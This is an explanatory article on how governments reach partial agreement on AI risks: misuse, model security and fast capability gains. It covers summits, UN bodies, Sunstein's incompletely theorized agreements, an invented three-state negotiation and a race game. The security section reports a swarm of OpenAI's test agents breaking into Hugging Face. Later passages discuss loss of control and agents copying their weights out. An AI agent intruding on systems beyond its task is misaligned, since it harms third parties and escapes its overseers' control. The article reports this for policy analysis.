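# Partial international agreement on AI risks: misuse, security and fast capability gains

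## The forums, the three risks and what counts as agreement

Partial international agreement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments agree on some dangers, or on some measures against them, while still disagreeing about others or about the reasons. Governments have sought it since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted delegations from every region, including one from China, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The usual candidates for agreement are deliberate misuse of AI systems, poor security around them, and gains in capability that are too fast for tests and rules to keep up with. Neither governments nor scientists agree among themselves about where AI will lead in the long run.

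### Misuse, security and fast capability gains

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological or chemical weapons. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which an employee of a multinational firm paid out about 25 million US dollars after fraudsters used AI to imitate the firm's finance chief on a video call. Making such imitations, known as deepfakes, takes little skill. Many of the tools are free and can be used anonymously, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) gathered evidence with more than 100 other experts.

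The definition specifies the user's intent but not who the user is. This matters in diplomacy because governments find it easier to condemn criminals and terrorists together than to discuss their own actions against each other. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, then a fellow at the think tank, observed that the Bletchley delegates discussed misuse mainly by non-state actors, although many people in Washington who work on AI and cybersecurity worry most about China.

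Security means protecting AI models, and the systems around them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. (National security is a different and much wider matter.) The intruder may be a person or an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion in which one unnamed participant blamed researchers at OpenAI. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing at the time. On that account, no person set out to harm Hugging Face, so the breach was a security failure without misuse. It also comes close to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably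 direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Fast capability gains are improvements that arrive sooner than tests, safeguards or rules can adapt. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The European Union has delayed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, during which a capacity doubling at the panel's pace would grow by a factor of about five to sixteen. A steady, well-documented trend is enough to cause this problem, but surprises make it worse. Frank lists reasons to expect some: developers scale models up quickly, connect them to other systems, and cannot try out every use in advance.

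The three risks increase one another. Weak security makes misuse easier, because a developer who runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts, but a thief with a copy can remove the filters. Open release has a similar effect, though the developer chooses it. Frank found delegates at Bletchley wary of open release because nobody can recall an open model once a dangerous ability is discovered. A jump in capability makes both problems worse, since a fraudster can do more with an hour's access, thieves have more reason to steal the model, and an agent has better tools for breaking in.

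### The long-term trajectory

The long-term trajectory is where AI development leads over years or decades, including whether and when it produces superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Frank found no technical consensus in 2023 on how far off superintelligence was. Some researchers thought it possible within the decade, and others thought language models were too flawed ever to reach it.

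More evidence has not resolved the disagreement. In February 2026, Bengio and his co-authors still called the overall trajectory "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). They think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply because AI begins to speed up AI research. Every side can find support in present systems, because the leading ones may manage some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, which covers the same report. The question also stays open for a political reason, which is that a government that expects superintelligence soon has grounds to accept burdens now that would look foolish to a government expecting a plateau.

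### Where governments and experts meet

The most visible forum is the leaders' summit. The host chooses the guests and the scope, and both affect what the guests can agree on. Britain limited the Bletchley summit to the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, and invited nine countries that belonged to none of the older groups that deal with AI, such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). France, as host of the G7 at Évian in June 2026, had the heads of AI companies join the leaders for a working lunch.

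The United Nations has the widest membership. General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created two bodies, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they must give governments one report on existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

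The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts two days at most. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries at the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, though Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue as including all 193 member states. Resolution 79/325 gives the Dialogue seven topics, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps in developing countries, human rights and open-source software. The list does not name misuse, theft of models or the speed of capability gains. The Assembly also restricted both bodies to the non-military domain, so their remit excludes the uses of AI that rival armed forces most fear in each other.

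The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN text that led to both bodies. The Assembly may decide at that review whether either body continues.

Bilateral talks involve fewer parties and can go into more detail. The most important pair here is the United States and China, which hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. Diplomats call official talks track 1 and talks between private citizens track 2. Track 1.5 talks bring together private citizens and some officials, who attend unofficially.

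Unofficial dialogues let experts explore what governments are not ready to negotiate. But Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. Even safety techniques can carry this risk. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it easier to steer and so more useful to a rival. Guest and Williams therefore recommend topics such as testing practices, lessons from regulation and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

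### What a text commits a state to

The chair's summary is at the bottom of the scale. It gives the chair's own account of a discussion and binds nobody. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed in Geneva: AI's promise and its wider implications, divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The resolution did not require any delegation to endorse the wording.

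An expert statement commits the people who issue it, but no state. One example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which lists research priorities, including assessing loss-of-control risk.

In a scientific assessment, an appointed group of experts states what the evidence shows, how sure they are and where they disagree. Governments usually commission it, which gives it a standing that a private statement lacks. The nations at Bletchley mandated the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Bengio and colleagues point out that the experts kept full discretion over the content. A government that nominated an adviser has therefore backed the procedure, but has not thereby accepted any of the findings.

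A joint declaration is made by the states themselves. Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as generally non-binding, though it may have political or moral force. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word to avoid legal duties. Some declarations are binding, however, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty.

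Bilateral arrangements vary more than any other output. Two governments may sign a memorandum of understanding, exchange formal notes, or announce that they will do something. In September 2026, for example, Washington announced an incident channel with Beijing, a standing line for warnings about serious AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Sometimes the public sees only each side's own account of a meeting. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* relied on the Chinese account for the pledge of closer cooperation on AI because the United States had not yet released its own.

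A treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to create rights and duties under international law. Most agreements called treaties need domestic ratification. States can also build a treaty in stages, starting with a framework convention and adding protocols with specific obligations later.

This order ranks legal commitment, not depth, which is how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it offered more optics than clear commitments. An informal promise to telephone before an AI incident spreads could well change the parties' behaviour more.

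### Consensus without shared belief

A UN body adopts a text by consensus when no delegation formally objects or asks for a vote, according to legal opinions collected by the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law. Delegations can put their reservations on record without blocking the text. At the commission's twentieth session, for example, France did not oppose sending a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly, but it had the report record its view that the draft had shortcomings. On another occasion, the commission's report described a decision on arbitration as unanimous, and African members replied that there had never been a consensus on one of its paragraphs.

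Resolution 79/325 shows why the word "consensus" is weak evidence of how far states agree. The UN's page on the Dialogue says the resolution was adopted "by consensus", while the UN General Assembly's voting record lists it as "Adopted without vote". Many UN bodies treat the two phrases as equivalent, but according to one legal opinion in UNCITRAL's collection, adoption without a vote may be a sign that delegations do not feel closely associated with a text. The agreement did not hold when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a recorded vote, with 117 in favour and two against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

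The consensus procedure also gives every participant a veto. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts how Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013 at a conference whose rules required consensus, so the conference failed to adopt it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote days later, with 154 states in favour. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* says that roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. It explains that states accept the veto because the Assembly can only make recommendations, and a government is more likely to act on one it has let pass than on one it voted against. A consensus text on AI misuse is therefore good evidence that no government objected to the wording strongly enough to block it, but it does little to show that they all see the same danger.

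### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Meetings have become more frequent. Tanner and colleagues count several major gatherings within about six weeks in summer 2026. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their Shenzhen meeting was the third between the two leaders that year.

- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
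- **March 2024:** Chinese and Western scientists meet in Beijing and issue a joint statement on AI risks.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain host the AI Seoul Summit.
- **22 September 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- **16 November 2024:** Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discuss AI and nuclear weapons in Lima.
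- **January 2025:** The first International AI Safety Report appears.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **July 2025:** China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325.
- **3 February 2026:** The second International AI Safety Report appears.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
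- **February 2026:** The UN scientific panel begins its three-year term.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **15–17 June 2026:** France hosts the G7 summit at Évian.
- **1 July 2026:** The UN panel launches its preliminary report.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its first session in Geneva.
- **July 2026:** The second Singapore Consensus appears.
- **17–20 July 2026:** China hosts the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
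- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

### Four views of partial agreement

Observers of these meetings draw four different conclusions. Some want governments to start with the risks they agree on, because work against misuse, theft and sudden capability gains doesn't require a common forecast. Sceptics reply that competition, above all between the United States and China, leaves such agreements without substance. Two other groups object to the choice of risks. One prioritises present harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, and fears that talk of frontier models draws attention away from them. The other most fears loss of control and thinks the shared list omits the risk that should come first.

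The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. It depends on whether the texts that states have adopted require anything of them, and whether a scientific panel can give rival governments a common basis while its own members disagree. It also depends on whether a state will pay for precautions before it has decided how AI will develop, and whether rivals have kept narrow agreements in the past after their interests diverged.

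## The case for agreeing on the shared part first

The main argument for starting with the risks governments agree on is historical. States began with narrow, practical ways to reduce risk in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and built larger institutions later, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. On this view, governments can keep competing over chips and markets while acting together against the few outcomes that would be catastrophic for all of them.

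The piece names four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help for terrorists seeking biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of the public, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. It proposes that governments identify frontier models partly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. These models would be tested for the four dangers before release, and developers would report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Governments could adopt these measures without predicting whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

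As evidence of convergence, the GCSP piece cites South Korean and Chinese rules with a threshold near 10²⁶ operations, a draft bill in the US Congress with a comparable one, and reporting duties in California and New York. Officials in different places have evidently turned to similar tools. But no country has promised another that it will use them, and some of the other examples are frameworks that companies or laboratories wrote for themselves. The claim that nobody disputes the four risks is also too strong. The piece describes loss of control as the most debated of them, and it says hostile states have already used frontier models to automate cyberattacks. Some of the governments that condemn such attacks may also be carrying them out.

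A second argument is that summits now put bias, privacy, inequality and human extinction on a single agenda, and participants with different worries talk past one another. *Breaking Down AI Safety* (Hung, 2025) proposes adding specialised groups on smaller problems, where consensus is easier, and building a wider framework from their results. The paper would also keep the broad summits, because they bring in people whom a specialist meeting would miss.

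Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that states will never fully agree on one definition of AI safety, partly because their politics differ and partly because the science keeps changing. Requiring a common definition first would therefore delay cooperation indefinitely. China, for example, defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments do, but it still took part in the first two AI safety summits.

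### Agreement without a shared theory

All these arguments assume that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing on why. The best-known account of how this happens comes from law. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, asked how courts can function when judges disagree about liberty, equality and the purpose of punishment. He answered that judges reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result and a modest reason for it without trying to resolve the deeper theory.

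In one of Sunstein's examples, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. People can also agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that the driver Jones broke it, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, the US Supreme Court justice, on why the federal Sentencing Commission relied on history instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said that there were good arguments in opposite directions, and that anyone who asks friends to rank crimes by seriousness will find that their lists do not match.

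In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) says that people who cannot resolve an abstract question move to something more particular, and offer no broader explanation than the case requires. Judges have good reasons to work this way. They have many cases and little time, and they must keep working with colleagues who hold other views. A judge who decides a case without attacking a colleague's deepest commitments also shows that colleague respect.

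Sunstein noticed that people can also agree on a principle but dispute how it applies. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. American legislators have created large agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and others then had to decide what those words required. People may also agree on a middle-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination, while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and what it means for affirmative action.

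In AI diplomacy, a text in which governments favour "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is an agreement on a principle, while a promise to report the theft of a model within 72 hours is an agreement on a particular. Vague texts can be useful. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) thinks abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech" are crucial to writing a constitution. But in a passage quoted by Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), he warns that they can hide large disagreements about particular cases. A text's particulars are therefore better evidence than its principles of whether governments have agreed on a measure against misuse.

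A judge must decide the case and the parties must obey, which weakens the comparison between courts and summits. A government can leave a negotiation if it dislikes where the talks are heading, and if it signs an agreement, usually no court will make it comply. Sunstein's account explains how states with different philosophies could agree on the same rule, but it does not explain why they would keep it.

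### From judges to AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy to address a split between scholars who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worked on the future dangers of far more capable systems. They feared that policymakers would start to treat the two groups as rival lobbies. They contrast a 2003 public dispute between Drexler and Smalley, which helped to fix a caricature of nanotechnology, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biotechnologists set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA.

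They set two conditions for an incompletely theorised agreement. The underlying disagreement must be relatively intractable, and the parties must urgently need to deal with some shared practical problem. They count a disagreement as intractable if nobody is likely to settle it soon, or if the people involved lack the time and capacity to reason it through. Such disagreements can arise from scientific uncertainty as well as moral philosophy, especially where nobody knows how to get the information that would settle them.

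The dispute over AI's long-term trajectory meets the first condition fairly easily, since more evidence has not resolved it. The second condition, urgency, is harder to judge. Fraud and break-ins are already happening, so governments have reason to act on them without a forecast. The urgency of addressing fast capability gains, however, depends partly on forecasts. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they are assuming the problem is urgent and the debate is stuck when they recommend such an agreement. They add that others may contest both assumptions.

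Stix and Maas expected the two groups to agree in some areas, including on the publication of research that others could misuse. One scholar may want more caution there because criminals could exploit the work, another because of the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open. Rules against AI-generated disinformation are a similar case. Stix and Maas also note that a rule of this kind can be adopted without assuming that AI will become more capable, and can remain useful if it does. That advantage applies directly to governments as well.

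Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement may be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons do not know at what point those reasons will lead them to disagree. It may also be premature, since parties that rush to adopt one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led them all to prefer another. Stix and Maas therefore regard the device as a stopgap and expect deeper debate to follow. They also warn against vague drafting. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" looks like agreement but commits nobody to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests creates a specific commitment. Parties that settle for the vague version get what Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, in which they stop debating principles without having agreed on a policy.

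The argument is somewhat weaker for governments than for scholars. The two groups of scholars wanted to persuade the same policymakers, and neither gained much from the other's weakness. Rival governments often gain from each other's weakness, so sceptics expect them to sign only agreements that require them to give up nothing.

### How it differs from overlapping consensus and compromise

The political philosopher John Rawls used a related term, overlapping consensus, for cases where people of different religions and moral outlooks support the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own outlook. Sunstein saw the resemblance but said he was more interested in people who can agree on particulars despite disagreeing on abstractions, while Rawls was more interested in the reverse. A communist state and a liberal one would have an overlapping consensus if each held, as a matter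 of justice, that human beings should keep authority over machines, but they can agree on a reporting deadline without sharing that principle.

Rawls also distinguished his idea from a truce. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) wrote that an arrangement resting only on the interests of individuals or groups is "a mere modus vivendi" and depends on circumstances that happen to coincide. When the balance of power shifts, the stronger party has no reason to stay. The warning applies to AI because an incompletely theorised agreement can rest on principles, interests or both, and interests are likely to dominate between rival states. However, Basu (2021) argues in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that Rawls underrated prudence, and that people who reason from their own interests can still restrain themselves and cooperate. If so, an agreement based on interests may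 last as long as those interests do, which could be a long time for a danger like bioterrorism.

In a compromise, a party accepts a term it dislikes in return for one it wants. If a government would still want everyone to follow a clause without the rest of the deal, it has its own reason for the clause; otherwise, it accepted the clause only in exchange for something else. Treaties usually contain both kinds of clause, but they fail differently, since a compromise is in danger as soon as one side stops providing what it agreed to give in return.

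### Three governments and five clauses

An invented negotiation shows how the sorting works. Alta is home to leading AI companies. It expects progress to level off and worries most about terrorists and criminals. Borea expects AI systems to escape human control within ten years. Cora buys its AI abroad, has no settled view of superintelligence, and fears dependence on foreign companies and governments. They consider five clauses, one at a time, and ask of each whether they would want all three countries to follow it. (Weights, in the table, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy of them can run it.)

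| Clause | Alta (fears criminals) | Borea (fears loss of control) | Cora (fears dependence) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test the most capable models for help with cyberattacks and bioweapons before release | Yes: terrorists get less help | Yes: the results show how fast abilities grow | Yes: it cannot test imported models itself | Accepted |
| Developers who keep a model's weights private protect them to an agreed standard | Yes: thieves would remove the filters | Yes: an AI agent would find it harder to copy itself out | Yes: a tampered model could end up in its banks | Accepted |
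| Each government warns the others of a serious AI incident within 72 hours | Yes: criminals reuse their methods abroad | Yes: small failures of control give warning of larger ones | Yes: it would otherwise hear last | Accepted |
| Nobody publishes the weights of the most capable models | Yes: criminals could run them without filters | Yes: nobody can recall them | No: open models are its alternative to foreign suppliers | Rejected |
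| Nobody trains a more capable model until experts agree that people can control it | No: it doubts the danger and would lose its lead | Yes: it fears such a model above all | No: a halt would keep today's leaders in front | Rejected |

The three governments all accept testing, protection of weights and incident warnings, though no two have the same reason for any of these measures. Alta can support protecting weights without believing in loss of control, because the security measures that stop a thief also hinder an AI agent. Borea loses the most under this method. No other government supports the halt in training, which Borea cares about most, and the method selects clauses by how widely governments support them, regardless of how bad the danger would be if Borea were right.

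The clause on published weights would require a compromise. Alta could offer Cora cheap computing power in exchange for its vote. Cora would then accept a ban that it thinks is bad for itself, and it would have good reason to leave the agreement if the computing power stopped arriving.

The example also shows how an agreement can be brittle. Suppose a company in Alta trains a powerful model and, instead of releasing it, uses it internally to speed up AI research. The testing clause applies "before release", so the company has no duty to test. Borea protests that this is the kind of system it worries about, while Alta sees no problem because criminals can't reach the model. Both have read the clause correctly, but they supported it for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different conclusions in a case nobody discussed. Drafters can reduce this danger by working through such cases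 in advance, though that brings back some of the argument they had hoped to avoid.

### Why a shared lower bound can be enough

Each government in the example wanted rules that all three would follow, but it might prefer that the other two follow them while its own companies cut corners. Whether it gives in to that temptation depends on how dangerous it thinks cutting corners is, and here too the governments may not need to agree on much. A two-player game with illustrative numbers shows why.

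Two governments each choose to race, which means deploying AI before anyone has tested it properly, or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A government that races alone gains an advantage g, and the one that held back loses d by falling behind. Each racer also adds a probability q of an accident that costs both sides L. A lone racer therefore gets g − qL, and the other side gets −d − qL. If both race, the advantages cancel out and the risks add up, so each gets −2qL. (Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the risk, but for small values the error is negligible.)

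If a government expects the other to hold back, it gets 0 by holding back too and g − qL by racing, so it races only if q is below g/L. If it expects the other to race, it gets −d − qL by holding back and −2qL by racing, so it races only if q is below d/L. With g = 3, d = 6 and L = 100, the two thresholds are 3% and 6%.

| Accident risk added by each racer (q) | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for holding back alone | Payoff if both race | Best choice |
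|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | −8 | −4 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 4% | −1 | −10 | −8 | Do what the other does |
| 5% | −2 | −11 | −10 | Do what the other does |
| 7% | −4 | −13 | −14 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

At 2%, both governments race and each ends up with −4, although both would have been better off with 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which an agreement without enforcement does not solve. At 7%, neither government needs an agreement, because each does better by holding back even if the other races. Diplomacy can help most in between, at 4% or 5%, where each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

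Suppose one government puts q at 4% and the other at 5%. Both estimates are above 3%, so each government prefers to hold back if the other will. They need to agree only that q is above 3%, not on its exact value. Each must also believe that the other's estimate is above 3%, because a government with a lower estimate would race even if it had promised not to.

Even this does not guarantee success, because two governments will both race if each expects the other to. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is the better choice when p is at least (d − qL)/(d − g). That threshold is two thirds for the government at 4% and one third for the one at 5%. The less worried government therefore needs stronger assurance that its rival will hold back, and anything that lets it check on that rival helps it more than further warnings about the dangers of AI.

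The game also shows what would break the agreement. The threshold applies to the risk that a government's own racing adds, so a government that considers its rival reckless, adding 8%, and its own laboratories careful, adding 2%, will race even though it believes that AI is very dangerous. Increasing the gain from racing alone from 3 to 6 raises the lower threshold to 6%, and the governments at 4% and 5% both go back to racing. Sceptics think the real gain is at least that large. The game also leaves out uncertainty about where the danger begins, though researchers have tested how people cooperate under such uncertainty in laboratory experiments.

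### What rivals can safely share

Rivals need to do some joint technical work to check on each other, and that work carries its own dangers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of such work. They asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in national infrastructure, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm.

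Bucknall and colleagues judge verification one of the two easier areas. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing a company used in a training run. A rival learns little from such a check about how to build better models, because the check can be limited to claims both sides already know. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre may still learn about its security systems, and a partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it that lets them fake compliance later. Developing the software in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds flaws, would make such a flaw harder to hide.

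Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, are the other area where agreement is easier, since they mostly record what all parties already know. Two of the candidates that Bucknall and colleagues discuss closely match clauses that Alta, Borea and Cora accepted. One is a common definition of an AI incident, so that national reporting systems can exchange information. The other is a standard for protecting model weights, which states could write together while keeping their own defences secret, as they already do with international standards for cryptography. The main danger is that states and companies will use standard-setting to promote their own interests, as both have done before.

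Shared infrastructure is riskier because a jointly owned computing cluster can be used to build harmful systems as well as to study safety, and a partner may tamper with it. The risk of sharing evaluations, or tests of what models can do, depends heavily on what is being tested. Tests for false or biased output reveal little, but tests for dangerous abilities may require techniques for getting the best possible performance from a model, which a rival can use to improve its own. A good measure of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a target to optimize for.

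This complicates the case for beginning with tests before release, which the GCSP piece calls the strongest point of agreement. Governments can promise each other to run such tests and write a protocol for reporting that they did. But if they keep the most sensitive tests to themselves, each has to take the other's word for the results. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private, which might one day ease the problem.

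The ranking rests on analysis, with no attempt to measure how much good cooperation in each area would do. Verification is also far from ready. The mathematical methods that can prove a program correct do not yet work on language models, and methods for checking the use of specialised chips are at an early stage. A government that needs two-to-one odds that its rival will show restraint will for now have to base much of its confidence on other evidence, perhaps intelligence or the rival's past conduct.

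Researchers are less hesitant to work together. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has also been the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American work on the subject has no foreign co-author. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting of AI researchers in Singapore in April 2025, tried to show these researchers where to start. It identifies areas of mutual interest, where competitors give away little by sharing and benefit when others have fewer accidents. These areas include verification, standards for managing risk, and some risk evaluations. It compares AI developers to rival aircraft makers, who exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry.

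Companies and governments can apply that test without having an opinion on superintelligence, but the test favours research with little commercial or military value. A leading developer that considers only its own interest will not share a safety method that also makes models more useful, even if the method would prevent accidents in other labs.

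## The case that competition empties these agreements

Governments face the same temptation as that developer. Sceptics of agreements between rivals make four arguments, about relative gains, shallow promises, verification and changes of government. If relative gains matter most, rivals should often refuse to sign, but if the problem is that the promises are shallow, they should sign readily and comply easily.

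### Who gains more

A relative gain is what a state gets from a deal compared with what its partner gets. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) starts from three premises: no authority above states protects them or enforces their promises, a partner may later become an enemy, and gains in wealth or technology can become military power. A government that accepts these premises may refuse a deal that would benefit it because a rival would gain more. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, even if they don't want to dominate anyone.

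*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) restates Grieco's formula for the value a state places on a deal. In simpler notation, the formula is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. In Lieshout's example, the state expects 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, U is 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, which is just enough for the state to accept. If k rises to 0.8, U falls to −3 and the state rejects a deal that would have brought it 25.

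The theory describes American and Chinese suspicions fairly well. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slows everyone down favours China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". These fears cannot both be correct about the same clause, because only one side can gain more from it than the other. But neither government knows in advance which side that will be, and if each plans for the bad case, both will refuse.

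The choice of risks can also affect who gains an advantage. In the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing describes defining AI risk as a new arena for competition. On this account, American talk of "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while European talk of ethics extends the EU's expertise in regulation.

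Lieshout accepts the realist premises but thinks Grieco makes the wrong comparison. A state should compare a deal with what will happen without one. Suppose that, without a deal, criminals using AI would leave each side worse off by 30. At k = 0.8, the state values that outcome at −30 and the lopsided deal at −3, so it signs. Lieshout's own example is an alliance, which a state may join even if it hates how much its ally will gain, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

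The United States and China can treat terrorists and fraudsters as a common enemy. Limits on capability are harder to agree on because they affect how far one country is ahead of the other. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* makes a similar distinction, which says that the two countries share an interest in human survival but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. In principle, one side could compensate the other to close a gap in gains. Grieco notes that Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, which helped to attract Norway to a proposed economic arrangement. Advanced chips would be the obvious compensation for the United States to offer China, but it restricts them largely because it worries about relative gains.

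### Promises that cost little to keep

International lawyers often observe that states keep most of their agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this may show only that the agreements required little. They compare the lawyers to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them after rehearsals are cut by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break.

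The argument also depends on deeper agreements making cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As a treaty requires deeper cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from compliance, so each side must threaten longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%. States that are unwilling to punish one another will therefore agree only on small changes. In AI, the most obvious punishment is a ban on chip exports, but this threat is much weaker if the United States already restricts those exports for other reasons.

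Downs and colleagues find this pattern in several well-known agreements. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would fit the pattern if it required companies to run tests they already run.

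Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, belong to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school. They assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this statistically, since there is no clear way to decide how many respected borders would offset Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the assumption is plausible because officials have no time to recalculate the national interest every week. Once a treaty becomes routine, an official who wants to break it has to persuade all the others. Negotiation can also change a government's view of its own interests. On this view, most breaches result from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and the remedies are consultation, technical help and openness, with little role for punishment.

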